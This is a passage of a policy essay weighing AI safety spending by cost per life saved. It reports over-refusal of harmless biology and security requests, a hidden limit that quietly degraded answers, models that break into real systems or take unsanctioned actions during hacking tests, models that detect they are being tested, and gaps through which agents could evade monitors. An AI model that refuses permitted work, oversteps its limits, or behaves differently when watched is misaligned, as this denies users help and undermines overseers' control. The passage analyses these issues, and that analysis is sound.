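Cost per life saved puts the disagreement in simpler terms. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion on AI safety, and this lowers the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans by 0.01 percentage points. The expected number of deaths falls by 34,000, at about $300,000 each. The middle row of this table uses what $10 billion would achieve in Jones's baseline case:

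| Reduction in each American's risk | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | About $300,000 |
| 0.00012 percentage points | About 410 | About $25 million |
| 0.000001 percentage points | 3.4 | About $3 billion |

The three rows of the table have the same spending and differ only in how well it works. In the top row, AI safety would be one of the best bargains in this subject, close to Morrall's cheapest car-design rules. In the bottom row, it would be about as wasteful as EPA's proposal on the land disposal of hazardous waste.

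At the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the $10 billion is worth spending if it prevents about 700 expected deaths. That means lowering everyone's risk of death by about 0.0002 percentage points, or one chance in 480,000. Nobody has measured whether AI safety work does this, and it is hard to see how anybody could, since a disaster that kills everyone can happen only once. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test or how many dangerous requests a filter blocks, but they don't know how much improving either one lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

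The answer also depends on whose lives count. An AI catastrophe on this scale would also kill people outside the United States. If the United States paid the whole $10 billion and gave equal weight to all 8 billion or so people, every cost per life in the table would be about 24 times lower. The middle row would fall from $25 million to about $1 million. American regulators don't usually count foreign lives this way, and whether they should is a value judgment.

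### Guesses about the risk

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but she asks how the public could judge whether officials are spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective.

One reply is that the decision may not require a precise estimate of the risk. If the risk is below one in 480,000, spending $10 billion on it can't be worthwhile by the value of a statistical life, even if the money removes all of it. Above that level, the decision depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and someone who thinks it is 10 percent could therefore agree to spend the $10 billion, provided both think it would remove even a small part of the risk. They would still disagree about spending $300 billion.

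Chevalier also doubts that a VSL drawn from ordinary dangers predicts what people will pay to prevent extinction, and she uses asteroids as a test. She estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defense and has halved the chance of a devastating strike. Over ten years, this comes to about $0.75 million per American life saved. Her figure counts a strike by an asteroid that could destroy a city as killing every American. Excluding those strikes raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, still far below any official VSL. If more asteroid defense was available at that price, the country was spending too little on it.

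Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the same number of separate deaths added together, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense at all. The example is evidence of what governments do, but Jones was asking what they should do. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a case similar to Jones's for catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on prevention, without relying on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

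A country that pays to make AI safer also protects other countries, which gives them a reason to leave the spending to it. AI companies face the same temptation. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that each lab can reason that the race will continue without it, and that it may be safer than its rivals (Gilson, 2026). He suggested taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

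### Too few people to hire

A more practical objection is that the field couldn't use so much money well. The blog The Counterfactual estimated that a few thousand people work on AI risk, with 30 to 60 deciding on grants, and concluded that research can't absorb billions of dollars. It suggested spending the billions on media campaigns and lobbying for AI laws, because those industries already exist. They can absorb the money, but they might not reduce much risk. The same post described a well-reviewed AI documentary that sold only about 64,000 tickets.

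Coefficient Giving partly agrees about the shortage. It says that staff time is the main limit on its own work and that there are more promising projects than people to do them. But it nearly tripled its commitments in a year by making larger grants and approving them faster. Higher salaries can also attract researchers from other work, and money for computing lets the same researchers run more experiments.

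This is a good answer at the present scale, but a weak one at the scale Jones proposed. One percent of GDP is $310 billion, and hiring 10,000 researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion, about 3 percent of that. The rest would have to go to computing or other purposes, or take the form of lost income, as in the pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by shutting down part of the economy. A country that slowed AI development would lose some of the benefits of AI, and that loss would count as spending on safety.

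### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as research on how to make AI follow people's intentions, and later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Some critics within the field think technical safety work does more harm than good because it gives AI companies skilled engineers and a reputation for caution.

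This would be a countervailing risk of the kind Graham and Wiener described. Suppose $10 billion of research directly lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but faster progress raises it by 0.004 points. The net reduction is 0.006 points, and the cost per life saved rises from about $300,000 to $490,000. If faster progress adds more than 0.01 points, the research can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

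Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a company that divides its computing among safety research, capability research, and customers. Moving computing from customers to safety early on lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent in one case, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. Also taking computing from capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. Committing the computing before anyone knew how well safety research worked had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

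Gan had to assume how effective safety research is, so these results can't show it. But they suggest a reply to the critics, which is to choose the kind of safety work carefully. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is less likely than a new training method to make it more capable. Neither Gan nor the critics have measured how much safety research speeds up AI in practice.

### If the danger is imaginary

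Some people think AI can't cause human extinction, or that the chance is too small to take seriously. Jones replied in his interview with Gilson that even a 1 percent chance of disaster would justify large expenses, so nobody has to believe in a 90 percent chance to act. His argument applies to people who think the risk is small but real, but not to someone who puts it at one in a million. Removing that risk completely would prevent 340 expected deaths, so if it cost $10 billion, each death prevented would cost about $29 million.

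A skeptic could still support a smaller programme. By the Department of Transportation's VSL, eliminating the same one-in-a-million risk would be worth up to $4.8 billion, but removing a hundredth of it would be worth only $48 million. Some of that money could pay for research into whether the danger exists, which would be useful to both skeptics and believers if its results could change their minds.

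## Do AI safeguards spend too much on small risks?

People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may also object to safety work because it can make useful models worse. An AI safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training, filters, monitoring or limits on access. Much of the downside of safeguards is wrongful refusals, which don't appear in a budget. In a wrongful refusal, a model turns down a harmless request because a safeguard misclassified it as harmful.

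### Harmless questions about proteins

The strongest evidence that safeguards have gone too far comes from biology. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three questions about designing and analyzing proteins. The task was the same within each set, and only the target changed. It was a human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. They called this last group dual-use, because the answers could help either research or weapons. In May 2026 they put each question to 19 models five times. These are some of the refusal rates:

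| Model | Human protein (harmless) | Dangerous germ | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Refusals of harmless questions more than doubled between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use questions stayed at 100 percent. One of the harmless questions asked for a protein that binds to EGFR, which many cancer drugs target. The large increase in refusals brought no measured benefit, whereas even the third filter in the earlier example prevented 0.09 deaths a year.

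However, the test couldn't have detected a benefit. A model that already refuses every dual-use question has no room to improve, and the questions stated their targets openly, whereas Anthropic may have tightened its filter to catch people who disguise what they want. Weidener and colleagues have an interest in the result because they work at a company and had run into these refusals in their own research, but they published their questions and code for others to check.

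Grok's results suggest that many of the wrongful refusals were avoidable. It refused only 3 percent of the harmless questions and 82 percent of the dual-use ones. It is less clear whether it matters that Grok didn't refuse the other 18 percent, because the dual-use questions also described legitimate research, and refusing some of them may have been wrongful too.

Outside the fields that developers filter most heavily, wrongful refusals have become rare. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts from tests designed to provoke such refusals, and found that the older tests leave little room for improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

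Computer security is more like biology. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a national competition. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall and 43.8 percent of those for help making a system harder to attack. They refused students who said they had permission more often (21.8 percent) than those who didn't (11.6 percent). The models were from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the figures are weak evidence of today's rates. The tradeoff hasn't disappeared, though, since Anthropic reported that its newer Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

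### The falling price of a filter

Many of these refusals come from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic first published figures for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is 19 conversations. The increase wasn't statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

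A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the extra computing at about 1 percent and the refusal rate at 0.05 percent, which it called an 87 percent drop. The drop in refusals is probably much smaller than that, because the two figures come from different measurements. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions more directly:

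| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

By these figures, refusals fell by about a third. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so this filter's rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05 percent. The measured improvement in protection could also partly be luck. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, and they would have found about four at the first version's rate.

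The fall in computing use is too large to explain this way. The second version gave better protection but used 50 percent more computing, as one would expect if each further step takes more computing than the last. Engineers then found that a check that reuses calculations the model has already made could screen all traffic with very little computing, and send only about 5.5 percent of it to the classifier that needs much more. The catalytic converter similarly lowered the cost of cleaner cars.

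By a rough calculation, the filter does not have to reduce risk by much to justify its computing cost. Suppose half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 went to serving customers. At 1 percent of that spending, the filter would cost about $200 million a year. Using the Department of Transportation's VSL, it would have to prevent 14 expected deaths a year to justify that cost. If the danger is an engineered disease that would kill a million people, the filter would have to lower its yearly probability by one in 71,000. At the 2025 cost of 23.7 percent, it would have to lower the probability by about one in 3,000.

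### From narrow filters to broad ones

Protection became more efficient, but Anthropic then added much more of it. In 2025 its co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company wasn't trying to block every misuse and wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" ones, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In June 2026 the company released Fable 5, its most capable public model, with filters that covered most requests about biology and chemistry and many about computer security.

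When a request triggers one of these filters, a less capable model, at first the older Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions, but the filters affected some kinds of work much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the older model took over on roughly 8 percent of one outside firm's mixed set of tasks, while another firm found a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent on biology and security questions.

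Anthropic knowingly chose broad safeguards, writing in its launch announcement that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It said it no longer trusted a narrow filter in biology because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

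*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends the choice on similar grounds. A user whom the filters send to the older model 5 percent of the time would otherwise have had to use it all the time.

This is a good argument if delay was the real alternative. Suppose a doctor uses the model for biology a fifth of the time, and better filters are two months away. For those two months, she loses a fifth of the new model's advantage with broad filters and all of it with a delay. A full-time biologist loses the same either way, so broad filters leave nobody worse off than waiting would. They do leave people worse off than a launch with narrow filters would, and the main disagreement is over whether that launch would have been safe.

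The strictest period was short. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it, so that it triggered about 85 percent less often. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through. In September some users also began to see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions on security questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Such large cuts within two months suggest that many of the interventions had protected nobody, though Anthropic needed some of that time to learn which ones.

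### Who goes without help

The safeguards still burden professional biologists the most. After the August change, Fable continued to pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Security researchers have a similar problem. Fable 5.1 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's tests of hacking skill because Opus 4.8 answers the questions.

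Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted researchers less restricted access. OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for useful research, but it opens the program only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A large drug company can probably get through such vetting more easily than a small university laboratory.

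AI researchers had a different complaint, which was that Anthropic had planned to make Fable less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic made the limit visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden limit is worse than a refusal, because a user who is refused can try another model.

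None of these figures measures the loss, because they don't show what people did after being refused. Many would have accepted the less capable model's answer, rephrased the question or gone to a competitor. A company that helps customers choose between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic loses some revenue when users switch, but the biologist may lose very little. The loss is larger if the competitor's model is worse, or if a refusal stops an automated process that nobody is watching.

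Delayed medicine could easily be the filter's largest drawback. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a week would lead to about 190 deaths, far more than the 14 expected deaths the filter would have to prevent to justify its computing cost. To offset those 190 deaths, the filter would have to lower the chance of the million-death disease by about one in 5,200. Nobody has shown that a filter has delayed a drug by a week, but a critic could reasonably ask AI companies to look for such delays as carefully as they look for misuse.

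### Three weeks without two models

The U.S. government imposed a drastic AI safeguard in 2026. On June 12, within two weeks of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

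The public explanation was brief. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) tied the ban to cybersecurity concerns, and Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing national security concerns.

From what is public, the ban looks a lot like giving up benefits to remove the last part of a risk. Fable 5 already had filters against hacking, so the ban could remove only the danger that got past them. It also blocked the more than 95 percent of sessions that triggered no filter. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, was meant for people who defend important computer systems, and they lost it too. Shutting it off may therefore have created a countervailing risk.

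But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general way around the filters in a short test before the launch. If officials had evidence that attackers could do the same, a brief shutdown while they investigated could have been sensible, much like the first weeks of evacuation at Fukushima. The shutdown was also less disruptive than it sounds, because customers could go back to the models they had been using a few weeks earlier. The order's breadth is harder to defend. It covered people who were unlikely to be hackers, such as a foreign accountant working in Ohio, and by including them the government in effect withdrew the models from everybody.

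### What the laws add

Legal compliance is probably a much smaller cost. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the European code, and it was already publishing safety policies and test results before either took effect. Only work the company would not have done anyway counts as a cost of the laws, and that work is hard to separate from the rest.

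Suppose a developer hires 50 people at $500,000 a year each to do the additional work, for a total of $25 million a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin, that would be a serious expense, at 5 percent of revenue. For Anthropic, it would be less than 0.1 percent of what it spends on computing at its present rate. At the Department of Transportation's VSL, $25 million a year is worth spending if it prevents about two expected deaths a year.

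The number of staff is invented, but even ten times as many would cost less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on computing. Conflicting definitions and deadlines could raise the cost by making the company do the same work several times. A better objection would be that the reports change nothing, so even a small cost is wasted.

### Why these hazards?

Anthropic uses formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to judge how dangerous a model is and what protection to require. The system card for Fable 5.1 has about 30 pages on these weapons and hacking, and about six on child safety and mental health. Page counts are a crude measure, and the longest safety chapter, at 49 pages, is about whether the model behaves as intended. But the filters that switch users to another model also concentrate on a few subjects.

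Anthropic mainly argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also argues that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities he couldn't find anywhere else. This is a good reason to give a rare danger more attention than its past victims alone would justify. A third filter is meant to stop rivals from copying the model by collecting its answers. Anthropic says that copies might lack safeguards, but stopping them also protects its business.

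The concentration may still have a downside. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide or self-harm, and it largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions the models receive on Claude's own website. This cost far less than a biology filter. Other companies that build products on the models write their own instructions, so their users may not have received the same protection.

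### Applying the three signs

Residual-risk chasing has three signs: the last step is expensive, the remaining risk is small, and cheaper ways to reduce risk remain unused.

| Safeguard | Expensive last step? | Small remaining risk? | Cheaper options unused? | Does it show the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow weapons filter, 2026 version | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Tighter biology refusals in Opus 4.7 | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Probably wasteful |
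| Fable 5's broad biology filter at launch | Yes, for biologists | Not according to Anthropic | Not ready at launch | Cannot be judged |
| Fable 5.1's security filter | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be judged |
| Withdrawal of June 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Cannot be judged |
| Disclosure laws | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |

The second sign is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows how many deaths to expect if any of these safeguards were a little weaker. Anthropic's tests indicate that Fable 5.1's underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That makes it hard to call the risk trivial, but the tests don't measure how many people would try or how many of them would succeed.

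The Opus 4.7 case is the strongest because it doesn't depend on this number. If refusing twice as many harmless questions stopped no additional attacks, it was a waste however large the danger is. Anthropic could respond to this criticism by publishing what the tighter filter caught that the old one had missed.

Fable 5.1's security filter is a harder case. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, so the filter still blocks more defensive work than the one on Opus 5. It blocks searches for weaknesses in compiled software, which attackers are more likely to need, but allows the same searches in source code, which defenders usually have. That is a sensible way to block less defensive work. The remaining margin is worth keeping only if the attacks it stops would do more damage than the blocked defensive work would have prevented, and Anthropic's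 refusal rates don't show whether that is true.

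## Do AI safeguards leave large risks thinly covered?

An AI developer's incentives are almost the reverse of a regulatory agency's. OSHA could order refineries to spend $82,000 per worker on benzene controls because the refineries would pay, so an agency has reason to ask for too much safety. A developer has reason to spend too little on safeguards, because it pays for them itself, while most of the harm from a disaster caused by one of its models would fall on other people.

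Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and the company responsible is worth $500 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it bears at most 5 percent of the damage. A safeguard that lowers the chance of the disaster by one in 10,000 is worth $1 billion to the world but only $50 million to the company. If the safeguard costs $200 million, it is worthwhile for the world but not for the company's shareholders.

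Competition widens the gap. If the safeguard also delays a release and so shifts $300 million in profit to a rival, it costs the company $500 million. The cost to the world is still about $200 million, plus whatever customers lose by waiting, because the rival gains the profit the company loses. And if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay may not prevent any harm. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this "a race to the bottom" in a Los Angeles Times interview carried by Magzter. He also called the American industry "completely unregulated", which stopped being true a month later, when California's SB 53 took effect.

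Lawsuits, departing customers and angry governments make companies bear more of the harm than this example suggests. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its two best models because of the June 2026 export order. But these pressures work best on harms that happen often and leave someone able to sue. Companies can learn from the growing number of wrongful-death suits that families have brought over chatbots and suicide, but they can't learn the same way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

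### Safe because the models are weak

Theory can't show how much protection is missing. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. It put the risk at "low", up from "very low" in February. Its argument begins with the claim that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic was less confident in its safeguards, and thought it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

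Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

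A low risk is not in itself a sign of underinvestment, since spending heavily to restrain a model that couldn't do much damage anyway would be a form of residual-risk chasing. But a model's limited ability protects people only temporarily. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. If safeguards take longer to build than abilities take to arrive, a company that waits for a measurable danger will build them too late.

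Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that one important safeguard is getting weaker. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

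Models increasingly suspect they are being tested. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not behave well elsewhere. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March about Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6.

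### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute compares companies more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index it gathered evidence on nine developers up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the overall results and two of the six areas:

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
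|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company scored higher on existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, than on current harms. One would expect this if companies neglect rare disasters, but also if nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people. In the second case, a low grade partly reflects how hard the problem is. The experts graded against an absolute standard and called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate".

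The grades are also based mainly on what companies choose to publish, most of which the institute can't check, so a careful but secretive company could score badly. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering was one of the indicators. Another indicator gave credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a company could reject that policy and still have excellent safeguards. These two indicators are a small part of the total, though, and can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's grades.

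The index's evidence on pledges is easier to interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

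A company can make a conditional pledge in good faith because, as Jones pointed out, it can expect the race to continue without it. But if every company reasons this way, none pauses, even when all of them would prefer that everybody did.

### What could they have done cheaply?

If cheap precautions remain untaken, the marginal cost of reducing the risk is probably still low. Checking for them is a better test of whether more spending would help than low grades, which don't show that it would.

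Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a clear case in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during four tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Checking whether a test meant to be sealed can reach the internet would have been far easier than searching all those transcripts afterwards.

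AISI made a different mistake by deliberately leaving the internet on in its own hacking test, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) shows that these changes took work from several teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Still, most testing had resumed by about October 1, two months after AISI reported the incident.

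AISI has no shareholders or commercial rivals, so the theory about developers' incentives can't explain its lapse, but inexperience probably can. Inexperience may also be why some precautions are missing at AI companies, in which case companies could add them fairly quickly as they learn from incidents.

Monitoring inside companies also has gaps. METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found ways agents could, in principle, have escaped the monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, though METR hasn't checked. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, according to Anthropic's own disclosures, unrestricted agents with access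 to sensitive resources had run unmonitored at the company.

Raising monitoring coverage from 94 percent to 100 percent may remove more than the last small part of a risk, depending on how agents misbehave. If they misbehave at random, covering the last 6 percent would catch only about 6 percent of the misbehaviour. But an agent that wants to avoid detection may look for the unmonitored channel, and then the last gap could matter more than everything already covered.

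By the same calculation as for Anthropic's weapons filter, closing this gap would be worth $20 million a year (an invented figure) if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that killed a million people by only one in 710,000.

Some omissions are even easier to fix. Anthropic had used a staff survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do such research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A larger survey with better questions would have taken very little effort.

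Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that work on responsible AI was growing but not keeping pace with deployment. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the same index found that leading developers consistently published their scores on tests of ability but published none for most safety tests. Running a standard safety test costs almost nothing compared with training a model. But a developer that doesn't publish a score may still have tested its model. It may prefer its own tests, and models already do so well on some of the older standard ones that another score would tell people little.

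Safety policies also cost little to write and publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no clear channel for whistleblowers. Five other developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that they could have done so earlier. These documents may not reduce risk, however. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

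### Signs that protection is improving

Some evidence suggests that safeguards are improving. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary from late 2025, reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. When the institute later replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

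Companies have also accepted some expensive delays. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 18 that it would slow its model development after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety. These delays show that the companies care about more than the next release. But both acted after incidents had embarrassed them, which fits the view that visible harms get more attention than possible ones.

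Outside assessors now have much better access as well. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic did have a veto and a right to redact for the October misalignment review, which was agreed under older terms, but it used neither.

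Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them.

METR's published criticisms make it hard to believe that it simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. Gyges is right, however, that METR has less authority than an EPA inspector, who can start a legal case. METR can only publish, and even then Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

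This is a serious loss if Cotra is right about what assessors are for. She wants them to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to judge the risk, because companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. She argues that outsiders would also weigh the risk differently, since they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than a company's employees from faster development.

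Other critics, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, would spend the money elsewhere. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, and they consider harms such as discrimination and inequality more pressing than a speculative loss of control. If they are right, companies' D's and F's for existential safety matter less. But their view doesn't imply that companies spend enough on safety overall. Only Anthropic scored above a C on current harms, and the Future of Life Institute thinks its measures understate those harms because they mostly leave out problems such as self-harm and AI-associated psychosis.

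### Too much and too little at once

A company could overspend on one AI hazard and neglect another, as Mendeloff thought OSHA did with chemicals. Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have each supplied half of the argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei listed safety measures that had lost the company business, including its strong biological safeguards. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had complained that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and that one of its two safety frameworks had no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

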